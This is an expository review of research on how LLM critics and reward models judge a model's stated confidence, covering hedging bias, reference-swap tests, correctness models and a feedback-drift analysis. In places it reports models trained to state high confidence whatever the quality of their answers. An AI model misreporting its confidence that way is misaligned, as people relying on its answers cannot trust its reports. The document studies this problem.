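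It is less clear what EMBER implies for the verdict itself. Its judges had no reason to pay attention to the hedge, whereas a critic is asked to grade confidence, which might make it more careful to separate confidence from correctness, or more easily influenced by the hedge. EMBER also includes no percentages, so it doesn't show whether a stated 30% would count against a right answer the way "I'm not sure" does.

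When a judge compares two answers, hedging can outweigh quality. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

Percentages and other numerical confidence scores can have a similar effect, at least on reward models. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to give each new response a single quality score, which developers use to train chat models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of each response from a standard test set, one with a random high confidence score added (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score. The paper gives the counts only in charts.

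The reward models preferred high confidence for both responses in each pair. That is reasonable for the better response, because a good answer should come with high confidence, but it is a fault for the worse one. When Leng and colleagues gave the better response a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than before. Training a chat model on such rewards encourages it to state high confidence whatever the quality of its answer. This fits their observation that models gave mostly high confidence scores after this kind of training and a wider range before it.

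This evidence is only suggestive for a critic like GPT-4o. A reward model produces one overall score and isn't instructed to assess calibration, although its input in this experiment did explain the confidence scale. GPT-4o is prompted to consider calibration, and the prompt's rule about incorrect responses works against any general bias toward high numbers. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on human preferences, so it may have some of the same bias. The best place to check is correct answers with weak reasoning, which the rule doesn't cover and where a biased critic would accept a stated confidence of 90%. Changing only the number in a response, as Leng and colleagues did, would reveal this bias in a critic too.

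Leng and colleagues also corrected this preference by training a reward model further on responses with random confidence scores, teaching it to prefer the high score on the better response and the low score on the worse one. Afterwards it preferred low confidence on the worse responses, and it could still tell better responses from worse ones about as well as before when they had no confidence scores. A Llama 3 8B model trained with the corrected rewards had an ECE 6.4 percentage points lower on grade-school mathematics problems and solved slightly more of them.

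## Whether the critic knows if the answer is right

Zong and colleagues tell GPT-4o that an incorrect response should come with low confidence, but GPT-4o can apply this rule only if it can identify which responses are incorrect. If it mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, it will grade a justified 90% confidence as too high, even if it interprets the number correctly. Judging correctness is much harder without a reference answer, because the critic has to estimate from its own knowledge how likely the student is to be right instead of mainly comparing two answers.

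### Comparing the answer with the reference

A critic may get even a comparison of "no" with "yes" wrong, because it has its own beliefs about dogs and seals, and Zong and colleagues tell GPT-4o in their prompt to take its own knowledge into account. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM judges respond when the reference contradicts their own knowledge. They took about 3,450 questions from four public question sets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. In a *random swap*, the replacement was the answer to another question in the same set, matched by type, so that a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 invented a wrong answer that could pass for a right one, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made up of. The researchers kept only replacements that conflicted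 with the judges' own knowledge.

Each question also had two candidate answers, both full sentences, one giving the original answer and the other the replacement. A judge saw the question, one reference and one candidate, and decided whether the candidate was correct. When the reference is swapped, the judge should accept the candidate that gives the replacement and reject the one that gives the original answer. This tests whether the judge grades against the reference.

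GPT-4o's decisions were right 96% to 99% of the time with the original references. Its accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points after random swaps and by 8 to 22 points after plausible ones. The table gives the percentage of right decisions under swapped references.

| Question set | Accepts the replacement, random swap | Accepts the replacement, plausible swap | Rejects the original answer, random swap | Rejects the original answer, plausible swap |
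|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 26.8 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| SciQ (school science) | 14.0 | 60.5 | 85.5 | 93.7 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 43.3 | 74.4 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| FreshQA (facts that may change) | 34.6 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 99.3 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly all of the original answers, which it would have accepted if it had simply substituted its own belief for the reference. It seems to have accepted an answer only if the answer agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. Other judges sided with their own knowledge over the reference. After random swaps on SciQ, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the original answer 77% of the time, even though the reference contradicted it.

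Lee and colleagues blame the judges' own knowledge, partly because of a further test. For questions where a judge's own answer differed from the benchmark's, they made the judge's answer the reference. Accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference agreed with them. But the original reference had contradicted the judge on the same questions and evidently lowered accuracy little, which complicates the explanation. A judge probably has to hold its belief firmly, or find the reference absurd, before it overrides the reference. Two other results fit that reading. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and further on stable facts than on fast-changing ones.

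The judges' written reasoning also supports this. One judge was given the actor Bing Russell as the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. It noted that the reference was wrong, recalled Shere Khan and rejected the answer that matched the reference. When GPT-4o reasoned before deciding, its loss after random swaps on SciQ rose from 49 to 66 points, but its loss after plausible swaps on PopQA fell from 11 to 2. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the SciQ loss to 34 points, which is still large.

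The problem seems to be much smaller in newer models. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points after random swaps on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the weakness. Their conclusion holds for model size within the Qwen and Llama families but fits poorly with the GPT-5 result.

Mistakes in real benchmarks probably resemble the plausible swaps more than the random ones, and on a yes/no question a wrong reference is just the opposite word. A critic that follows such a reference repeats its mistake. After plausible swaps, GPT-4o rejected the original answer at least 94% of the time and GPT-5 at least 96%, so either critic would nearly always judge the confidence of a correct, confident student "too high".

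Even a few wrong reference answers matter when the student is usually right. Suppose the student answers 95% of yes/no questions correctly and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, independently of the student's errors. The student will contradict the reference on 9.5% of the questions, and it will be right on half of those. If it states 95% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, yet half of the answers that the critic treats as confident errors are correct.

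Incomplete references cause a different problem. One question in the experiment asks for a word that means the separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism", but GPT-4o answered "secularism", which many people would accept. Here a critic does better if it uses its own knowledge instead of strictly following the reference. A more useful critic would flag the disagreement so that a person could check the question. Zong and colleagues' supporting facts might also help a critic accept a surprising reference or detect a mistaken one, but the judges in the swapping experiment had no such facts.

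### Estimating correctness without a reference

For most questions that people put to a chatbot, no reference exists. The critic then needs an estimate of

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{question}, \text{response}).$$

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, call a system that provides this estimate a *correctness model*. They collected long-form responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and had a judge with the official answers label each response right or wrong. They then trained language models on roughly 10,000 labelled responses from a particular student. The trained model is given a question and a response and asked whether the response is correct. Its estimate is the probability it gives to "yes".

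Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were each trained to predict their own correctness and each other's, to test whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can predict it.

| Predictor | Student | Accuracy of prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 84.4% | 0.875 |
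| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 80.7% | 0.788 |

AUROC is a better guide here than accuracy, because Qwen gets about 83.5% of MMLU right, and a predictor that always predicts "right" would be nearly as accurate on Qwen's answers as either trained model. By AUROC, Qwen was the better predictor for both students, and it predicted Llama's correctness clearly better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject. When they removed the response and the predictor had to judge from the question alone, Qwen's advantage on Llama's answers almost disappeared (0.753 against 0.747). That supports their explanation, because knowing the right answer helps most when the predictor can compare it with the student's response.

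Models without this training show the same pattern. Among five small models tested in every combination, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five students, with AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84, and it scored lowest on its own answers. After training, Gemma3-4B predicted its own correctness with 69% accuracy, while the larger Gemma3-27B predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with 83% accuracy.

These results favour using a stronger critic, but training also mattered. The researchers trained a single Qwen3-8B, which they call a *generalized correctness model*, on pooled labelled responses from eight models. It reached an AUROC of 0.890 and an ECE of 0.023 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Qwen3-32B, four times larger but untrained for the task, had an AUROC of 0.833 and an ECE of 0.161 when it just stated a probability. Its ECE improved to 0.103 when the prompt included five similar questions with the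 student's past responses and whether they were right.

The small trained model predicted Llama3-70B's correctness far better than Llama3-70B's own probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584. A record of which questions models tend to get right can evidently make up for much missing knowledge. The trained model also did well on two students that were not in its training data.

New kinds of question were harder. A model trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself, with the same AUROC. But its probabilities were less accurate, with an ECE of 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data brought ECE down to 0.031.

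A critic prompted like GPT-4o but without the reference would most resemble the untrained Qwen3-32B. It could probably rank the student's answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right, but its estimate of that likelihood for any one answer could still be quite inaccurate. A critic that overestimates the student's chances by 15 percentage points will accept a good deal of overconfidence as appropriate.

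### What the student may know about itself

If a model has information about its own reliability that others can't get, a critic should give its stated confidence some weight even when the critic knows more about the subject. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like the one between Qwen and Llama can hide such information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models they studied, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A second model can therefore predict the student's success fairly well just by detecting whether it would succeed itself.

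They tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a question and predict whether the student will answer correctly. Some probes read the student's own activity and others read another model's. Over all the questions, reading the student's own activity gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, the probe on the student's own activity did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics. They suggest this is because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers of the network, which would fit a model retrieving a memory.

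The advantage is real but of limited use. It appears on roughly a fifth of factual questions, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Every probe was also much less accurate on these questions. The information is in the student's internal activity, so a critic that reads text can't use it unless the student puts it into words.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found little sign that models can tell which questions they in particular will get right. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If models knew their own abilities, one that said yes to a question should have done better on it than one that said no. After the researchers adjusted for differences in overall accuracy, it didn't. In their words, Claude's self-assessments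 were "just as likely to describe Gemini's actual performance as its own". On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when Moran and Whiting paired a model trained to reason with one that wasn't. The reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could. The researchers excluded this because they wanted to measure self-knowledge. But a student that states its confidence after answering, as Zong and colleagues' students do, can legitimately use its attempt as evidence, so Moran and Whiting's result may understate how informative its confidence is.

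The two studies don't contradict each other, since a weak private signal about factual recall could exist inside a model without affecting its output. Moran and Whiting also found that a simple classifier, using surface features of the text in which a model reasoned about its confidence, beat the model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. This is encouraging for critics, which also have access to that text. Hedging can mislead a judge that has a reference answer, but it is often useful evidence for a judge that doesn't. Xiao and colleagues found that the phrasing of a response contributed substantially to their predictions.

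### Whether the grader knows when it is wrong

A critic's mistakes would be less of a problem if its confidence showed which verdicts were likely to be wrong, because researchers could then drop those verdicts or send them to a person. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested this on automated marking of science coursework. Seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, decided whether a learner's written answer met a marking criterion and stated their confidence from 1 to 10. Even when given the criterion, the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time on average, so grading free-form text is much harder than comparing "yes" with "no".

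The average ECE of the stated confidence was 0.166, better than that of confidence based on repeated sampling or on the probability of the verdict word. But 86% of the pooled stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8. Larger models were more accurate, and their stated confidence had a lower average ECE (0.142, against 0.197 for smaller models). Their AUROC was still only 0.61 to 0.64, so their confidence was a weak guide to which decisions were wrong. A school that accepted a 10% error rate could use the larger models' stated confidence to automate 31% of the marking in one dataset, 17% in another and 4% in the third.

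Researchers can often correct a grader's probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes, as with the TriviaQA adjustment. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a correction learned on one kind of task works on another. Its judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including StrategyQA, the source of the grey seal question. Platt scaling, a common correction that fits an S-shaped curve to the judge's past scores and outcomes, made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers to a new domain. Temperature scaling, which only makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, made it worse in 9% of cases when fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new domain.

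Those two figures differ in both method and data source. Temperature scaling borrowed from another domain did harm in 13% of cases, and Platt scaling fitted to the new domain did harm in 12%, so choosing a simpler correction helped about as much as collecting new labels. These figures come from eight small judges with 40 questions per domain. The one frontier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with better probabilities, but borrowed Platt scaling made them worse on average, while 16 new labels improved them. Even a strong critic's probabilities therefore need checking on the kind of question it will grade.

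Errors that the critic shares with the student are harder to deal with, because the two models give the same answer. Suppose that on yes/no questions the student is right 70% of the time and the critic 90%. If their errors are independent, the critic repeats a tenth of the student's errors, and an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time. But if the critic, still right 90% of the time, is wrong only on questions that the student also gets wrong, it repeats a third of the student's errors, and an answer they agree on is right only 87.5% of the time.

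Models share errors, and repeated agreement can make a wrong answer look certain. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answer hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it, whatever prompt they had written, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

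A more tentative comparison with three Claude models suggests that choosing a critic from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Ding found that the two smaller GPT models and their Claude counterparts picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Ashuach and colleagues observed that models agree in which questions they get right or wrong, but that doesn't by itself show that they make the same errors, since two models can fail on the same question with different answers. On a yes/no question, however, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

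### Questions that favour a stronger critic

A stronger critic helps most when it can answer or check a question that the student finds difficult. The comparisons between Qwen and Llama and between the sizes of Gemma directly support this for academic knowledge of the kind in MMLU. The same is probably true of mathematics, where the student's internal activity gave it no advantage and a critic that can solve the problem in effect produces its own reference answer. However, GPT-4o's poor calibration on MATH-Perturb shows that a stronger model may not know whether it has solved the problem.

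The case is weaker for obscure facts. A larger model usually knows more of them, but the only evidence that a student has private knowledge concerns whether it has stored a particular fact. The case is weakest for questions like those in GPQA, where a capable model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. A reliable reference answer helps most with such questions. Once the critic has one, extra strength adds little to its judgment of correctness, as long as it is willing to accept a reference that contradicts the answer it would have given. The grey seal question falls in between. A stronger model is more likely to know how well both animals hear, but if most of what models read about seals is mistaken, the critic may well have learned the same mistake.

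## What a single confidence statement should be compared with

A critic needs a figure to compare the student's 90% with before it can call that confidence too high, even if it has read the 90% correctly and knows for certain that "no" is the wrong answer about the dog and the grey seal. One candidate is the outcome. The answer was wrong, so the ideal confidence was 0% and the student was 90 points too high. The other is the student's success rate on the question. If the student would answer correctly in 85 out of 100 attempts, and the critic sees one of the other 15, then 90% was only 5 points too high.

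Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define both standards. For a question *x* and a response *y*, let *C*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Response calibration* compares the stated confidence with *C*(*x*, *y*) for the one response that the student wrote. *Capability calibration* compares it with the student's expected accuracy on the question,

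$$\mu(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \text{student}(x)}\bigl[C(x, y) = 1\bigr],$$

which is the share of right answers over an unlimited number of attempts. The two differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one later. For a model that always gives the same answer, μ is either 0 or 1 and the standards coincide.

### How far apart the two standards are

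Yang and colleagues drew 100 responses to each question from three open models. In their plot of one model's results on the trivia set TriviaQA, success rates ranged from 0 to 1 both among questions where a single sampled response was wrong and among those where it was right.

A few unusual questions could produce a range like that, so an average is more informative. If a student's success rate on a question is μ, the average squared gap between μ and the outcome of one random response is μ(1 − μ). One can calculate this from the scores Yang and colleagues report for a baseline that states random confidence. The table gives its square root, the typical gap in percentage points.

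| Question set | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 28 | 22 | 18 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 22 | 26 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35 | 35 | 31 |

Whether a critic compares confidence with the outcome or with the success rate matters little on grade-school mathematics, where these models get most questions right every time. On GPQA, the outcome is typically more than 30 points away from the success rate, because it estimates that rate from a single attempt.

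Even a crude prediction can be closer to a model's true success rate than the outcome of a single response. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the success rate from a model's internal activity before the model had written anything. This prediction was closer than the response outcome for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, but slightly further away for Olmo.

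### Two students

Suppose two students answer yes/no questions. Student A always states 70% confidence and has a 70% chance of being right on every question. Student B always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. A critic grades each confidence statement only by whether the answer is right, calling it "appropriate" if so and "too high" if not.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
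| Stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Success rate on each question | 70% | 60% |
| Correct verdict by success rate | Appropriate, always | Too high, always |
| Critic returns "too high" | 30% of answers | 40% of answers |
| Critic returns the correct verdict | 70% of answers | 40% of answers |

Student A is perfectly calibrated and student B is 30 points overconfident on every answer, but the critic's rates of "too high" verdicts for them differ by only 10 points, which is the difference between their error rates. The confidence the students state has no effect on the verdicts. If B lowered its stated confidence to a perfectly calibrated 60%, it would still get "too high" on 40% of its answers.

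A critic that also checks for underconfidence can do worse. Suppose it returns "too low" whenever the stated confidence in a right answer is below 80%. One of Zong and colleagues' comparison methods assigns that figure to right answers. Student A now gets "too low" on 70% of its answers, "too high" on the other 30% and never "appropriate". Student B, the overconfident one, gets "appropriate" on 60%.

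GPT-4o also takes the student's reasoning into account, so its verdicts may not be this bad. But they get worse the more strictly it applies the rule that a wrong response should have low confidence.

The critic could detect student B's overconfidence from the outcomes by giving each one a Brier score and averaging the scores. The expected score is the squared gap between stated confidence and success rate, plus the variance of the outcomes, which the student can't change by stating a different number. Yang and colleagues prove that the squared gap alone is the Brier score under capability calibration. Student A scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and student B scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If B lowered its confidence to 60%, it would remove the 0.09. The average works because each outcome counts in proportion to how far the confidence was from it. A bare "too high" leaves out that distance, which matters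 once a student trains on it.

### The case for judging by correctness

Judging confidence by correctness is easier to defend than the example of the two students suggests. Once the student has written its answer, that answer is no longer random and is either right or wrong. Someone about to act on it doesn't need to know about the 99 other answers the student might have given. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend response calibration for assessing a single response, and they prove that the ideal confidence under it is 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one.

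The student also states its confidence after it has answered, when it can consider its solution as well as the question. Suppose it solves problems like this one 80% of the time, but the third line of this solution contains a multiplication error that it would find on a second reading. Stating 80% confidence would then be careless, and a critic that returns "too high" and points to the line would be giving good advice.

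Lower confidence on wrong answers also improves AUROC. Student A's AUROC is 0.5 because it states the same confidence for every answer. If it stated even slightly lower confidence on its wrong answers than on its right ones, its AUROC would rise to 1.

Verdicts based on outcomes contain some information that would help with this. Suppose A's 70% is an average over easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and equally many hard ones, which it gets right 45% of the time. The outcome critic would return "too high" on 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones. Any single verdict may be unfair, but "too high" verdicts would be more common on the hard questions, where A's confidence should come down.

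This defence holds only to the extent that the student could tell its wrong answers from its right ones. If A can't tell them apart, it can respond to such verdicts only by lowering its confidence on some answers at random. Stating 50% on a random 30% of them would leave its expected AUROC at 0.5 and raise its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.222.

The argument from visible errors supports a standard slightly different from correctness, since a right answer with a mistake in its reasoning also deserves lower confidence. The argument also depends on the critic looking for such mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests AI judges for known biases, including fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. A critic that is given the reference answer could easily do the same.

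### What the student could have known

In the grey seal example, the student may rely on a false belief about seals that it can't distinguish from its true beliefs, even by rereading its answer. If beliefs it holds this firmly are right nine times out of ten, 90% was the best figure it could have given. The critic can give a better figure only because it has the reference answer.

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Local Calibration* that the right figure for a single case is hard to find because most datasets contain each case only once. This makes it impossible to estimate, or even define, the probability that a particular prediction is wrong.

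A language model is a partial exception because a researcher can ask it the same question again, but this varies only the student's wording and reasoning. If a false belief leads it to answer "no" every time, its success rate on the seal question is 0%, and a stated confidence of 90% is as far off from that rate as it is from the single outcome. Ding's repeated runs of GPT-4.1 suggest that this is common on hard questions. The success rate is still a better standard than one outcome, but it can require knowledge that the student didn't have.

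Luo and colleagues' solution is to average over similar cases. For a given prediction, they take other predictions with similar confidence, give more weight to those with more similar inputs, and compare the group's average confidence with its accuracy. A very narrow group comes close to the individual case but contains too few predictions for a reliable comparison, while a very wide one gives the usual overall average, which can hide large errors.

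Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an extreme example in which a system tells every patient that its diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. The true chance is 20% for half the patients and 100% for the other half, so the system is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 40 percentage points for every patient. Luo and colleagues found a milder version in an image classifier. In the confidence range where its overall calibration was best, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, but among similar images it was 4.1 points. The overall gap was smaller because overconfidence on some kinds of image cancelled underconfidence on others.

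For the seal question, a suitable group might be other questions about animals' senses on which the student states about 90% confidence. If it gets only 60% of those right, 90% is too high, and the student could in principle learn this. If it gets 90% right, the critic should call its confidence "appropriate" even though this answer was wrong. A critic needs a record of the student's earlier answers to apply this standard, and GPT-4o's prompt contains none.

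### Hindsight and outcome bias

Without such a record, a critic could still try to judge from the response alone whether 90% was reasonable at the time. It would have to ignore the reference answer, and people are bad at ignoring what they know. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes two relevant biases from psychology.

*Hindsight bias*, which Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975, makes an outcome seem more likely once people know it happened. In a typical experiment, participants read about a situation that could end in several ways and estimate the likelihood of each ending. They then learn what happened and estimate again. Their second estimates are higher for the actual outcome and lower for the alternatives.

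*Outcome bias*, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied in 1988, leads people to rate the same decision lower when it happens to turn out badly. Participants rate a decision whose result depends partly on luck, such as a medical choice or a gamble, then learn the result and rate the decision again. The probabilities stay the same, and in some experiments participants see them, so only the result can explain a change in the rating.

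Yang, Schemanske and Searle found outcome bias in people's trust in an automated adviser. Seventy-five participants tried to recognise pictures with help from a computer program that was right 70% to 90% of the time, and rated their trust in it after each trial. Wrong advice reduced their trust more when their final answer was wrong than when they overruled the program and got the answer right.

Either bias would make a critic too harsh on wrong answers. A critic with hindsight bias would overestimate how obvious "yes" was, and so underestimate how much confidence the student's reasoning could justify. A critic with outcome bias might accept that the reasoning supported 90% confidence and still mark the student down. The rule about incorrect responses in Zong and colleagues' prompt builds in something like outcome bias. If GPT-4o follows that rule, it might give the same verdict even with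 better judgment.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for hindsight bias with a task close to a critic's. Each model read a business scenario in which independent evaluators had estimated a quantity, and then assessed their estimate. Half the prompts also gave the true value, which the evaluators hadn't known. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if seeing the true value moves the model's answer towards it. All 20 models had positive scores, averaging 0.33. GPT-4o scored 0.34, and the range was from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model, which often failed to choose an answer, to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

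Newer models seem to avoid hindsight bias better, at least when a researcher warns them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. A model first estimated how likely a consequence was without knowing what had happened. In a separate conversation, it learned that the consequence had occurred but had to estimate from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome, probably by only a few points, which is the reverse of hindsight bias.

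The instruction to ignore the outcome accounts for part of this. When Jhang removed it, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points. Those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting rose by only 0.9, probably too little to return them to its original estimates. Jhang doesn't identify a cause, but the models may have been overcorrecting, and they may have seen the situations in training.

These results are encouraging for a critic built on a current model, but they come from a single-author preprint and concern estimates of everyday events. A model that can ignore an outcome when estimating how likely it was may still give a student's confidence a lower grade because the student's answer was wrong.

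### Whether to withhold the reference answer

Telling a critic to ignore the reference answer is the easiest remedy, but apart from Jhang's result, the evidence is against it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct make yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. They then gave the models the information and told them to ignore it. This partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but it moved individual decisions further from those the models made without the information.

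For GPT-4.1, the average distance, measured in log odds, was 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them. A separate call that left out this information avoided the problem because the model had nothing to ignore.

A critic could likewise grade the response in a call without the reference answer or the supporting facts, so that it couldn't mechanically apply the rule about incorrect responses. But a strong model may get the correct answer, "yes", without the reference, and then withholding it changes little.

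Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can suppress knowledge of this kind in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told nine models to answer 477 forecasting questions as though they knew nothing after a certain date. A 52% performance gap remained between pretended and real ignorance, and models optimised for reasoning pretended less successfully than others. The knowledge that makes a stronger model useful as a critic therefore also makes it harder for the model to grade as if it lacked that knowledge.

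If the critic really isn't given the answer, it has to estimate each student's chance of being correct without help. If it overestimates both students' chances by 15 points, it will put student B's success rate at 75% and still correctly grade 90% as too high. But it will put student A's at 85% and wrongly grade a perfectly calibrated 70% as too low. It will also miss some errors that the reference would have helped it find. For example, if it makes the same mistake about seals as the student, it will grade 90% as appropriate. That grade may be fair to the student, which had no way to detect the mistake, but it doesn't help a person relying on the answer.

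A compromise would be to grade twice. The critic would first judge the response without the reference, then judge it again with the reference, which it could use only to identify a specific mistake the student might have caught. If the verdict changed and the critic couldn't name such a mistake, researchers would have reason to suspect that the outcome alone had changed it. Christian and Mazor used a similar arrangement, showing each model the decision of its blinded copy. The models mostly kept to that decision, and the researchers could see every case where they didn't.

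Grading twice doubles the number of calls and still doesn't supply the student's record. If students A and B wrote the same answer with equally good reasoning, the critic could not detect that A's 70% is accurate and B's 90% is 30 points too high.

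## What the verdicts teach if a student learns from them

Suppose students A and B now adjust their confidence in response to the critic's verdicts. One unfair verdict does little harm, but hundreds of verdicts push their stated confidence towards a particular level. A simple calculation, not taken from any of the studies, shows what that level is.

An idealised student answers many questions of one kind and is right with probability *p* on each. It states a confidence *c* that doesn't depend on the question, and changes *c* slightly after each piece of feedback. Because *p* stays fixed, the student becomes calibrated only if *c* settles at *p*. The critic's feedback depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right.

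### Where the confidence settles

In the simplest version, the critic returns "too low" after every right answer and "too high" after every wrong one, and the student moves *c* up or down by a fixed step *s*. The average change per answer is

$$p\,s - (1-p)\,s = (2p-1)\,s.$$

The current confidence *c* doesn't appear in this expression, so nothing stops the student's confidence from drifting past the right level. It drifts up to 100% if the student is right more than half the time, and down to 0% if the student is right less than half the time. Student A starts out perfectly calibrated at 70%. With steps of one percentage point, its confidence rises by 0.4 points per answer on average and reaches 100% after about 75 answers.

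Making the critic more tolerant is not enough. Suppose it returns "appropriate" whenever a right answer has a confidence of 80% or more, or a wrong one has 30% or less, and the student then leaves *c* unchanged. Between 30% and 80%, the drift is the same as before. Above 80%, only wrong answers change the confidence, so it falls back to 80%. Below 30%, only right answers change it, so it rises to 30%. Confidence therefore settles at about 80% for any success rate between 50% and 100%, and at about 30% for any success rate below 50%. A student that is right more than half the time on every kind of yes/no question will end up stating 80% on all of them, with an AUROC of 0.5.

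A critic can also suggest a number, as GPT-4o did for the seal question. If it suggests 80% after each right answer and 20% after each wrong one, and the student adopts the average, the result is

$$c = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

A student that is right 90% of the time then states 74% confidence, and one that is right 10% of the time states 26%. These numbers are too close to 50%, but their order is correct, so AUROC is unaffected. Targets of 100% and 0% would give *c* = *p*.

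That result depends on the student averaging the targets, which a language model may not do. A model trained on text ending in "80%" or "20%" learns how often each occurs. If it then writes the more likely one, it will state 80% for everything it gets right more than half the time, much like the student with the tolerant critic.

Finally, suppose the step is proportional to the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and *c*, with a small constant *η*. The average change is

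$$\eta\,[\,p(1-c) - (1-p)c\,] = \eta\,(p - c),$$

which is zero only when *c* = *p*. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer lowers *c* nine times as much as a right answer raises it, so *c* stays at 90% only if right answers are nine times as common. This is also how a student would move if it reduced its Brier score a little after each answer.

| Feedback | *p* = 40% | *p* = 60% (student B) | *p* = 70% (student A) | *p* = 90% |
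|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed steps, with tolerance | 30% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average of 80% and 20% targets | 44% | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Steps proportional to the gap | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Fixed steps would work if the critic compared *c* with the student's success rate *p* instead of a single outcome. The critic would return "too high" whenever *c* was above *p* and "too low" whenever *c* was below it, so *c* would settle close to *p*. But any bias in the critic's estimate of *p* would carry over to the student. If the critic overestimated the success rate by 15 points, the student would end up 15 points overconfident.

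### What the critic's reasons could add

Zong and colleagues instead train their students to write critiques, and nothing in the training directly raises or lowers a stated percentage. The calculation therefore shows a risk of learning from verdicts based on outcomes, but it doesn't predict the results of their experiments.

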